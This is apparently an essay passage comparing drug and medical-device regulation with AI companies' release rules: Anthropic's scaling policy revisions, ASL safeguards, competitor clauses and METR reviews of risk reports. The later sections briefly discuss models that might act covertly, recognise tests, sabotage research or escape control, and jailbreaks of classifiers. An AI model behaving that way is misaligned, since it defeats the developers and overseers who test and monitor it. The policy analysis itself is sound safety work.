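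Across the registry, there were also fewer trials for patients who were likely to survive longer. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survive for five years. Just over 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Adjusting for the years of life lost to each stage of the disease made little difference to this pattern.

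Early cancers might get less research just because there are fewer promising ideas for drugs to treat them, so Budish and colleagues ran two tests. For some cancers, the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival. Among those cancers, there wasn't less research on the ones with better survival. The researchers also found that both private and publicly funded trials were rarer where trials would take longer, but the drop was steeper for private trials. A government should also prefer quick results, all else equal, so only the extra drop among private trials points to a distortion.

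The FDA had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, all of which relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 life-years because of long development times. This figure depends on uncertain estimates of how much extra research shorter trials would have produced and how much longer patients would have lived as a result. The evidence that companies favour short trials is stronger than the evidence for this total.

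The study can't separate the effect of patents from impatience among investors and managers. This matters because starting a patent's 20 years on the day a drug goes on sale would correct only the effect of patents. Surrogate endpoints would help with both causes and bring useful drugs to patients sooner, but a surrogate may measure the wrong thing. The FDA has turned down cancer drugs that delayed tumour growth without helping patients live longer. Accelerated approval, covered in a later section, is one attempt to manage this risk.

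### What happens after a drug is refused

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) used the FDA's letters and internal reviews to follow 302 new drugs first submitted to the agency between October 2000 and September 2012. The agency approved 151 on the first attempt and refused the other 151. By June 2013, it had approved 71 of the refused drugs, a median of 435 days after the refusal. The delays ranged from 47 days to about six and a half years.

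Many refusals didn't mean the FDA thought the drug was bad. In 24 cases, the company hadn't established the right dose. In 20, the trial had measured something that didn't reflect a meaningful benefit to patients, and in 11, the company had tested the drug on people unlike those who would take it. Another 23 drugs had satisfactory evidence of safety and benefit but problems with manufacturing or labelling. However, 20 drugs beat a placebo but didn't work well enough compared with existing treatments.

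These figures give a rough idea of how often a good drug fails its first review. If all 222 drugs that eventually won approval were good from the start, 68% of them passed the first review. The true pass rate for good drugs would be lower if some of the 80 drugs that did not win approval were good too. It would be higher if some of the 71 drugs approved after an initial refusal were unacceptable when first submitted, for example because the dose was too high. Refusing those drugs would have been correct, even though the companies later fixed the problem.

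A later approval can also mean that the FDA gave in rather than that a new trial removed the doubt. These cases are very different but look the same in the totals. The reasons for refusal offer some evidence about which happened.

| Problem at first review | Approved later (71 drugs) | Not approved by June 2013 (80 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit not shown well enough | 39% | 76% |
| Safety not shown well enough | 52% | 54% |
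| More deaths than in the comparison group | 0 drugs | 11 drugs |

Weak evidence of benefit was much harder to overcome than a doubt about safety, and no drug with more deaths in its trials won approval later. If the FDA had just been giving way to persistent companies, the drugs with the worst evidence should have done better. Luck also can't explain why 71 of the 87 drugs that companies resubmitted passed. If all 87 had been useless and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, one more attempt each would have produced about four approvals.

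But companies chose which drugs to resubmit, and they presumably dropped the ones they couldn't fix. The study also doesn't group the later approvals by what had changed. A delay of 47 days is far too short for a new clinical trial, so that company must have corrected something simpler or persuaded the FDA to read the existing evidence differently.

The figures stop in 2013, and refusals may have different causes now. Since 2025 the FDA has published its refusal letters, so outsiders can check individual cases. For each drug the FDA later approves, they can compare what the agency asked for in its letter with what the company supplied. If the FDA asked for another trial and then approved the drug without one, it needs to explain why it changed its mind.

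### Which findings apply to AI models

AI developers probably can't learn much about their own costs from the estimate that the 1962 law more than doubled the cost of a new drug. The law required long trials on patients, whereas a developer can run thousands of prompts through a model in an afternoon. The movement of American drugs to Britain may be more relevant. A patient in Ohio couldn't easily fill a prescription in London, but anyone with an internet connection may be able to use a model released abroad. If one country requires a strict test, its citizens could end up using foreign models that haven't undergone it.

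The bias towards short trials could appear in AI even without patents, because a model loses much of its value when a better one comes out. If a model stays competitive for a year, a six-month test uses up half its commercial life, whereas six months is only 2.5% of a 20-year patent. Developers would have a strong reason to avoid products whose safety takes months to establish, such as a companion chatbot that might make lonely people more isolated. They would also have a reason to prefer quick tests, such as checking the chatbot's answers to a set of prompts, even though these may not predict the slower harm.

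Deadline pressure comes from how people work, so there is no obvious reason it would affect only drug regulators. It could be worse at an AI company, where the reviewers work for the organisation that has announced the launch date. This would be difficult to prove, though, because records of 314 drugs weren't enough to settle the argument about the FDA, and an AI company may release only a handful of major models a year.

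Confidence in approved products will carry over to AI models only if users have a reason to trust the approver. A company that says its own model is safe gives them less reason than an outside body that has refused other models. Even where approval increases use, it won't make people better off if the extra use mainly harms someone else.

The FDA's refusal letters would also be useful to copy because they give reasons, while a pipeline's rejections come without them. But a drug company that learns why its trial failed usually has to find new patients for the next one, whereas an AI developer could retest on the same prompts. Each explained refusal would therefore require new safety data.

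## Evidence from medical devices

The 1962 law applied to every new drug at once, so economists have had to estimate what would have happened without it. Medical devices allow a more direct comparison, because the FDA has moved some types of device to lighter rules and left similar types under the old ones.

### Three classes of device

Since 1976, the FDA has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. It classifies whole types of device, such as soft contact lenses for daily wear, rather than individual products.

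| Class | Example | What a company usually needs before it can sell | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressors | Registration of its facility | 41% |
| II (moderate risk) | Daily-wear soft contact lenses | Evidence that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | 56% |
| III (high or unknown risk) | Coronary stents | Approval based on clinical evidence | 2% |

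The FDA's process costs a company about $24 million on average for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III one. These rough figures come from a survey of 204 companies, most of them at an early stage, which reported their own costs.

A device unlike anything on the market starts in Class III, even if it looks harmless, because nobody has established its risks. In 1997, Congress gave companies a way to request a lower class, but the process was awkward. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Facilitating Medical Device Innovation* (2012), a company first had to apply on the grounds that its device was similar to an existing one, even when both the company and the FDA knew it wasn't. The company could request a lower class only after the FDA had rejected that claim.

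### What happened when the rules got lighter

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied device types that the FDA moved down a class. For each type, Rogers measured how much an outcome changed after the move, then subtracted the change over the same years in similar types that the FDA hadn't moved. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general boom in medical technology. Rogers excluded moves from Class III to Class II that companies had requested, since a company might time its request to suit a product it was about to launch.

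In 1994, the FDA announced that it would move daily-wear soft contact lenses from Class III to the less strictly regulated Class II. It kept extended-wear lenses in Class III, so they can serve as a comparison. The announcement came about ten years late because the key evidence was in companies' confidential applications. Rogers credits the lighter rules with a later advance in soft lenses, which led to a patent worth $930 million.

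The table shows averages per device type per year. Changes are relative to Rogers's preferred comparison group, device types with similar records before the move.

| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Change | Class II to I: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (could be chance) |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | – | – |
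| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.9 (weak evidence) | 0.21 | −0.4 (weak evidence) |

After the FDA moved device types from Class III to Class II, patent filings rose by about 140% and submissions to the agency by about 315%. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600%, from a low base of one every 14 years for a typical device type to one every two years. Rogers found the patents by searching for keywords, so part of the rise in patents was probably in related products such as drugs. Counting only the patents that a language model identified as devices cuts the increase by about a third.

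Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually. Companies apparently already had products that weren't worth the cost of a Class III application, including some they may have been selling in Europe. Such products don't appear in an approver's records, because nobody submits them. The strict rules had mainly been keeping out newcomers. Submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews and by about 50% among the most experienced.

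Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Prices probably fell for outpatient procedures that used the devices, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Rogers reports a 32% fall, but the estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 27%. The fall was about 13% when professional medical coders, rather than a language model, matched the devices to procedures.

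### Whether the devices became more dangerous

Rogers concludes that serious adverse events didn't rise significantly after device types moved from Class III to Class II. This is limited reassurance, because only 12 device types made this move on the FDA's initiative, and a small, noisy sample can easily miss a real increase. A release rule that approves an AI update unless the data prove harm can miss real harm for the same reason.

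Reports of hospitalisation rose significantly against the preferred comparison group, by about three a year from a base of 0.25. But more people may have been using the devices, so each use could have been as safe as before. Rogers could not check this because it required knowing how often doctors used each type of device, and only three of the 12 types could be linked to insurance records. The evidence is therefore consistent with either no change in safety or a real decline.

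Reports of hospitalisation supposedly fell by 1.8 a year after devices moved from Class II to Class I, although there had been only 0.14 a year to begin with. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, suggests that a change in the FDA's database could explain this. The database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the agency was moving a large group of devices to Class I. Reports then increased both for these devices and for those they were compared with, so the "fall" means that reports increased less for the devices that had moved. A difference in how much the two groups' manufacturers reported could therefore look like a difference in safety.

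Rogers runs several checks in the latest version of the study. Reports from people other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison group. For 15 device types with usable insurance records, the fall remained after adjusting for the number of procedures. Recalls, which are harder to hide, eventually fell by about half, though the decline began only around seven years after the move. These results make it likely that safety improved, but they don't establish by how much.

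Even if the estimates are right, they apply only to the kinds of device the FDA chose to move. It selected types for Class I partly by a score based on past deaths and injuries, and moved types to Class II when it believed the lighter rules would be enough. All were established products. Fiedler doubts that the results for Class III would apply to the types that stayed in that class, and calls the overall effect on people's welfare "murky".

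### Lawsuits as a substitute for approval

Rogers's first explanation for how removing a safety review could make a product safer is that the review had been protecting companies from lawsuits. Before 1996, according to slides for an earlier version of Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators*, "virtually every court" held that Class II and Class III devices were protected from injury claims. A company whose device moved to Class I lost this defence and had to pay for the harm it caused. This could be expensive; Stryker's settlement over its hip implants cost about $1 billion.

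Liability also reduces a developer's incentive to test a bad product in the hope that it is approved by mistake. In the earlier example, where a trial costs $50 million and approval brings $1 billion in revenue, developers are deterred only if at most 5% of bad products are approved. If they had to pay $600 million in damages to injured customers, approval would be worth only $400 million to them, and that limit would rise to 12.5%.

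Liability works only if the company can pay. Suppose a company with $20 million in assets sells a device that has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the company can lose at most $20 million, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than $100,000 a year on halving the risk, although halving it would prevent $2.5 million in expected harm each year. Consistent with this, Rogers found that after moves to Class I, large companies filed more safety-related patents and had fewer serious events, while small ones improved less. Requiring small companies to carry insurance could help, because insurers would have a reason to check their products.

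A later change in the rules supports this explanation. In 2015, the FDA lifted the review requirement for more than 200 Class II device types, most of which no longer had legal protection from lawsuits. Patenting by new companies nearly doubled within two years, but Rogers found no significant change in injuries, deaths or recalls. So the review may have done little to make these devices safer, and removing it improved safety only when that also exposed companies to lawsuits.

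For the earlier moves, however, the US Supreme Court may deserve some of the credit that Rogers gives to the FDA. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court weakened the legal protection for Class II devices in general, so devices that moved to Class I in 1998 had already lost much of their protection.

Liability has another weakness for AI models, because a harm such as a long failure of a national power grid could cost more than even the largest developer could pay. That developer would then have the incentives of a small device company. Lawsuits also come after the harm, so they are a poor substitute for a safety test when the harm is irreversible.

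### Why the age of a product matters

Rogers's second explanation is that reviews become less useful as people learn how a type of device fails. When a type is new, a trial may reveal a danger that nobody expected. Decades later, engineers know the common failures and regulators can write standards to prevent them.

To test this, Rogers estimated the effect of each move separately, using the share of reports that were serious to measure safety, and compared it with how long that type of device had existed. The effects were better for older types. The fitted line crossed from harm to benefit at an age of about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. More than 80% of current Class III types are over 30 years old, so many might be candidates for lighter rules.

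These ages shouldn't be treated as precise cut-offs. The pattern was weaker when measured by the number of serious reports instead of their share, and for moves to Class I it could easily have been chance. A language model also supplied some of the introduction dates, and its dates agreed only fairly well with those Rogers found by hand. Waiting also has a drawback, since moves from Class III to Class II increased patenting most for the younger device types.

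The equivalent in AI would be how long AI has been used for a given purpose, since developers often replace a particular model within a year or so. Spam filters have been around for decades, and people know how they go wrong. A system that runs its own laboratory experiments is much newer, and a clean record on earlier systems would be weaker evidence of its safety.

### The cost of going first

The FDA takes longer to review the first device of a new kind than the ones that follow. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), Stern examined approvals of high-risk devices from 1977 to 2007. The first entrant spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), puts the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier research found no such delay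 for drugs, where the second entrant in a market waited about a week longer than the first.

Stern found little sign that the first device in a category gets a slow review because FDA reviewers need time to understand new technology. Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, were first approved in 1984. From 1997, the FDA put some newer designs into categories of their own. It still reviewed the first device in each new category slowly, even though it had known the basic technology for more than a decade.

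The delay seems to come from uncertainty about what evidence to provide. The first company has to work this out with the FDA, and its competitors can then copy the answer. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that when the FDA published guidelines for nine kinds of device, reviews of later applications became about 40%, or 6.1 months, shorter. Nine is a small sample, and the FDA may have published guidelines when it was already becoming more comfortable with a device. But the result fits the theoretical argument for telling developers in advance what evidence will be enough. Guidelines can also shorten a review without lowering its standard.

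Small companies are the least able to pay for a long review, and they seem to avoid being first to market with a new kind of device. According to the Smith School's account, the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers. Other causes, such as the higher cost of inventing a new device, could explain part of this gap, but it still suggests that unclear requirements discourage some companies from trying anything new.

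### When required testing is too light

The evidence so far mostly concerns rules that may be too strict. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studies a case where the rules may have been too lenient. From 2004 to 2013, Europe required companies to show only that a coronary stent, a small tube that holds open a heart artery, was safe before they could sell it. The United States also required them to show that the stent worked, usually through a large randomised trial.

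European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, while American doctors had 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But European doctors knew less about the stents they used. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, and those trials averaged 280 patients. For FDA-approved stents, the figures were 85% and 1,313 patients.

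Grennan and Town tested whether the extra evidence was useful by looking at European hospitals' use of stents that were going through American trials at the time. Use of these stents grew and became less erratic as the trials went on, which suggests that doctors were learning from them. Use of stents without an American trial showed neither pattern, although thousands of patients were receiving them. Doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, probably because no system linked each stent to what happened to the patient.

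Grennan and Town then built a mathematical model of how doctors choose between treatments when they are unsure how well a stent works. The table compares different amounts of testing, with the available stents and their prices held constant.

| Testing before sale | Patients who get a stent after a heart scan | Average loss per stent from misjudging its quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
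| European requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| European requirements plus a 12-month trial | 27.9% | $348 |
| European requirements plus a 24-month trial | 29.7% | $252 |

Without any testing, doctors would use stents about half as often and choose other treatments instead. This supports the earlier argument that approval can increase demand, an effect that was hard to see in the drug sales figures.

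Each extra month of testing adds less information than the one before, while patients keep waiting and companies keep paying. Given these costs, the best policy was to add about 16 or 17 months of trials to the European requirements, which would have raised the total benefit to European patients and companies by about 4% to 6%. American requirements were already close to the best level.

Europe lost less than this in practice because it could use the results of American trials for free. Including that information lowers the potential gain to between 1% and 3%. If the United States had stopped requiring its extra trials, Europe would have lost about 6% of the benefit it got from stents. A country with light rules can therefore look more successful than it is if another country pays for the evidence.

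The best length of testing also depended on how informative the trials were. If trials had provided a fifth as much information per month, almost no extra testing would have been worthwhile. With five times as much, the best length would have fallen to about 10 months and the gain would have risen to about 13% to 15%. Making a test more informative is worth more than making it longer, and a test that reveals very little may not justify any delay.

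Both markets already required evidence of safety, so these results concern whether a stent worked and can't show what would happen if a regulator stopped checking for danger. Stent buyers are also experts who follow new trials closely, so the benefit might be smaller for a product that people choose without reading the evidence.

The European Union has since tightened its device rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that, until recently, the claim that the resulting delays reduced innovation rested mostly on companies' own reports. It describes a 2026 model in which three extra years of patent-style protection for Class III devices would raise development effort by about 13%. An increase is plausible, but its size depends on the model's assumptions.

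### Claiming similarity to an approved product

Most devices that need a review never go through a full one. Instead, the company claims that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which saves it about $51 million according to the survey figures. All the gains that Rogers found when devices moved from Class III to Class II came from letting companies use this route.

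Clearing a device because it is similar to an older one makes sense when the older device has a good record and the differences are minor. Repeating a large trial for a new colour of contact lens would delay the product and reveal nothing new. But the claim of similarity is only as good as the evidence for the older device, which may itself have reached the market by claiming similarity to another one. The chain can end at a device from before 1976 that never had to pass a modern review, and small differences can add up, as in the bio-creep described earlier. In 2011, the US Institute of Medicine judged that this route was not enough to ensure safety.

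Metal-on-metal hip implants are the best-known failure of this kind. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip based on a claim that it was similar to earlier devices, without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after unusually many patients needed another operation. The similarity claim relied on a chain of earlier claims going back decades, to metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. The poor record of those early hips should have been a reason to require a trial, but the process required only that a new device resemble earlier ones.

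An AI developer makes a similar claim when it argues that a new model needs no full safety test because it is only slightly more capable than the last one. The argument is reasonable if the developer tested the last model thoroughly. If it didn't, someone has to measure how much more capable the new model is than the most recent one that was fully tested.

### Software that keeps changing

Updates to medical software raise the same question. A program that detects tumours in scans can improve as its developer retrains it on new images, but each retrained version is in some sense a new product. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers generally had to make a new submission for each significant change. A developer with a slightly better version therefore had a reason to hold it back until further improvements justified the paperwork.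 In the meantime, patients continued to get the older version, as they would after a false refusal.

The FDA now lets a company agree changes to a device in advance. The agency finalised its guidance on this in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews this plan together with the original product. If it accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

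Suppose the developer of the tumour program plans to retrain it every three months. The plan might require each version to find at least 90% of tumours in a fresh set of scans, with a stated level of confidence, before hospitals receive it. A version that passes can go out immediately. Changing the program to recommend treatments would fall outside the plan and need its own review. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new submission.

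A plan like this saves time without letting the developer choose the standard after seeing the results. Following it also reduces the correction for repeated testing described earlier. But the FDA now relies on the developer to run the later tests honestly.

Advance plans work best when the developer can predict the changes. Changes are harder to predict for a device built on a general-purpose language model, which can answer questions its developer never considered and may change whenever the company that supplies the model updates it. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper received more than 500 comments, and according to RAPS's *GenAI*, commenters disagreed about how the agency should regulate these devices.

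## Release rules at AI companies

Unlike makers of high-risk medical devices, AI companies have mostly written their own release rules and judged whether their own products meet them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first rule in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The rule's history shows what can happen when a developer promises to hold models back.

### Judgement instead of a statistical test

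These rules have no δ and no upper confidence bound. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that a developer whose model crosses a danger threshold make "a strong argument" that the model won't lead to a catastrophe. People then decide whether the argument is strong enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being risky too.

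Nobody can calculate how often a release rule based on judgement will lead a company to release an unsafe model or withhold a safe one. But a company using judgement can consider evidence that a test score leaves out, such as how well it protects its servers, and judgement may be the only option for harms too rare to appear in any test. However, a company under pressure can start to find weak arguments convincing, lowering its standard for release without changing any of the settings that would loosen a statistical test.

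Unlike a Seldonian pipeline, Anthropic's rule also lets the company release the model with stronger safeguards. These might be classifiers (smaller models that block dangerous questions and answers) or tighter security. Suppose a safe model brings a benefit of 100 and a dangerous one does a net harm of 1,000. Safeguards reduce the benefit to 98 but remove 90% of the harm. The table gives the average value of each choice.

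| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release as it is | Release with safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9 | 97.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 45 | 88.1 | 0 |
| 30% | −230 | 38.6 | 0 |
| 60% | −560 | −20.8 | 0 |

Releasing with safeguards is the best choice when the chance of danger is between about 0.2% and 49%. Without that option, the developer would have to withhold the model whenever the chance of danger was above 9.1%. But if the safeguards remove only half the harm, the upper limit falls to about 16%. So a developer who relies on safeguards has to test them as carefully as the model.

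### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's first policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to introduce a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to more capable ones.

PC Gamer quotes the original wording of Anthropic's policy, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this commitment. It ruled out training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

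Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details later. Its promise was therefore least specific about the models for which it would matter most. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it expected some later safeguards to be too demanding for one developer. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help to coordinate.

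The first problems were small. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic ways to get a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. One set of tests also wasn't designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required. The company judged that these problems had created little risk.

Version 2.0, published at the same time, extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a danger threshold. There were reasonable arguments for these changes. Anthropic had found that the three-month deadline made teams test often instead of well, much like the complaint that FDA reviewers rush to meet deadlines. But the company had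 missed several requirements and then relaxed them, and outsiders cannot tell from this whether the requirements were bad or just inconvenient.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody had established

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. But it could not rule this out, as it had done for earlier models, so it acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. In statistical terms, Anthropic's null hypothesis was that the model was dangerous, and when it could not reject this, it added safeguards instead of withholding the model.

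A precaution of this kind sacrifices far less than withholding the model, because most users still get nearly all of the benefit. It mainly affects people whose harmless questions look dangerous. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of those attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else would stop 950 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Most users would never notice, but a biologist might be blocked every day. Anthropic considers the overall cost to the company reasonable.

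About a week before activating the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with them. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal the model. The company argued that help with weapons becomes dangerous mainly when many people can use an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also thought few employees could carry out such a theft. This is plausible, but the timing leaves outsiders unable to tell whether Anthropic could have met the old standard.

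### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in its evidence on biological risk. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. The results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either, because a model can know a great deal of biology without being able to guide a beginner through the practical steps of making a weapon.

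A test that almost every model passes provides very little evidence. If 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 50% to only about 52%.

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large trial in a wet lab, where people work with real biological materials. The results were still ambiguous, and studies like this take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. By then, finding that the old model was harmless doesn't show that its successors are, although finding that it was dangerous would mean they probably are too.

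A rule that withholds a model until the evidence is clear would have required Anthropic to hold back each model while it waited for the trial, with no guarantee of an answer. Releasing with safeguards avoided that delay, though it didn't show how dangerous the model was. That uncertainty also weakened Anthropic's case when it tried to persuade other companies and governments to take precautions.

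Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for models that can do AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Even so, it took another precaution that was much less burdensome than refusing to deploy the model. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

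### Dropping the unilateral pause

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to hold models back regardless of what other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It said the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade others, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also said a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that define a trained model. RAND described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".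 Anthropic could have defined the higher ASLs to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

In the policy, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This extends the cost described earlier, of users switching to a less careful competitor, to the whole industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

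Anthropic also listed what the old rule had achieved. It had pushed staff to build better classifiers, and the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and the approach had influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. The list doesn't include any model that the rule kept off the market. By Anthropic's account, then, the rule's benefits came from the work people did to avoid a refusal, and a weaker threat might produce less of that work.

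Anthropic hopes to get the same effect from public goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. There is some evidence that this can work. In February 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a target of finding jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who are outsiders paid to find them. It reported success in October, almost three months early. But the company chose the target, had "moderate confidence" of reaching it and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence than passing a test set by someone else.

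Version 3.0 kept some commitments. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do, and it has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also made some promises that depend on what its competitors do, given here as they stand in version 3.4. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
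|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
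| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't cover what seems the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Suppose four companies are about to build highly capable models, and only three have strong protections. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply because the fourth company lacks strong protections. Anthropic could still choose to delay, and version 3.4 states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it wouldn't have promised to.

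### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also account for careless competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

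Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described some of the precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless other developers adopted them too. Whether the company follows the framework may depend on what those developers do.

OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite defaults. OpenAI applies its safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor has released a risky model. Anthropic applies its strictest standards only if it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that all its competitors are careful. Companies often know little about what the others are doing, and in that case OpenAI's rule is stricter.

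A clause like OpenAI's can still lead to the gradual decline that drug researchers call bio-creep. If companies' protections were scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI might start at 8 and move to 5 after a competitor released a risky model at 4. If another company then released one at 3, OpenAI could move to 4. It would be more protective than the competitor each time, and each change might add little risk to what existed just before. Comparing every change with the original standard, as in the simulations of medical software, would show how far the company had moved.

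The argument for competitor clauses is also much stronger for some harms than for others. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, refusing to release a similar one may protect few people. But a competitor's equally dangerous model doesn't make a company's own model any less likely to sabotage the company's research or escape its control, and releasing the second model adds a new risk to the existing one. A good clause would therefore let a company lower only the safeguards that the competitor's release had made pointless.

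### METR's reviews of the evidence

Outsiders need a way to check decisions that rest on judgement. Version 3.0 introduced outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has carried out several. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from models automating research. METR didn't think the report adequately supported that claim.

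In August, Anthropic published another report, *Risk Report* (2026), covering its models as of 15 July. The part on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, argues that the risk is low because the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that if something does go wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

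Anthropic lists some limitations of this argument, including that its models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either mistake would make a dangerous model look safe, and an assessment that comes out "low" for safe and dangerous models alike can't justify a release. The part of the argument that rests on limited capability will also weaken as models improve.

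In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's warning threshold. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with AI itself plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

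The measurements were too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the decision depended on judgement even though the threshold was a number. Anthropic had also changed the definition in version 3.4, a week before the date the report covers. The threshold would no longer count as met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. The company made the change because it wanted to detect self-reinforcing progress.

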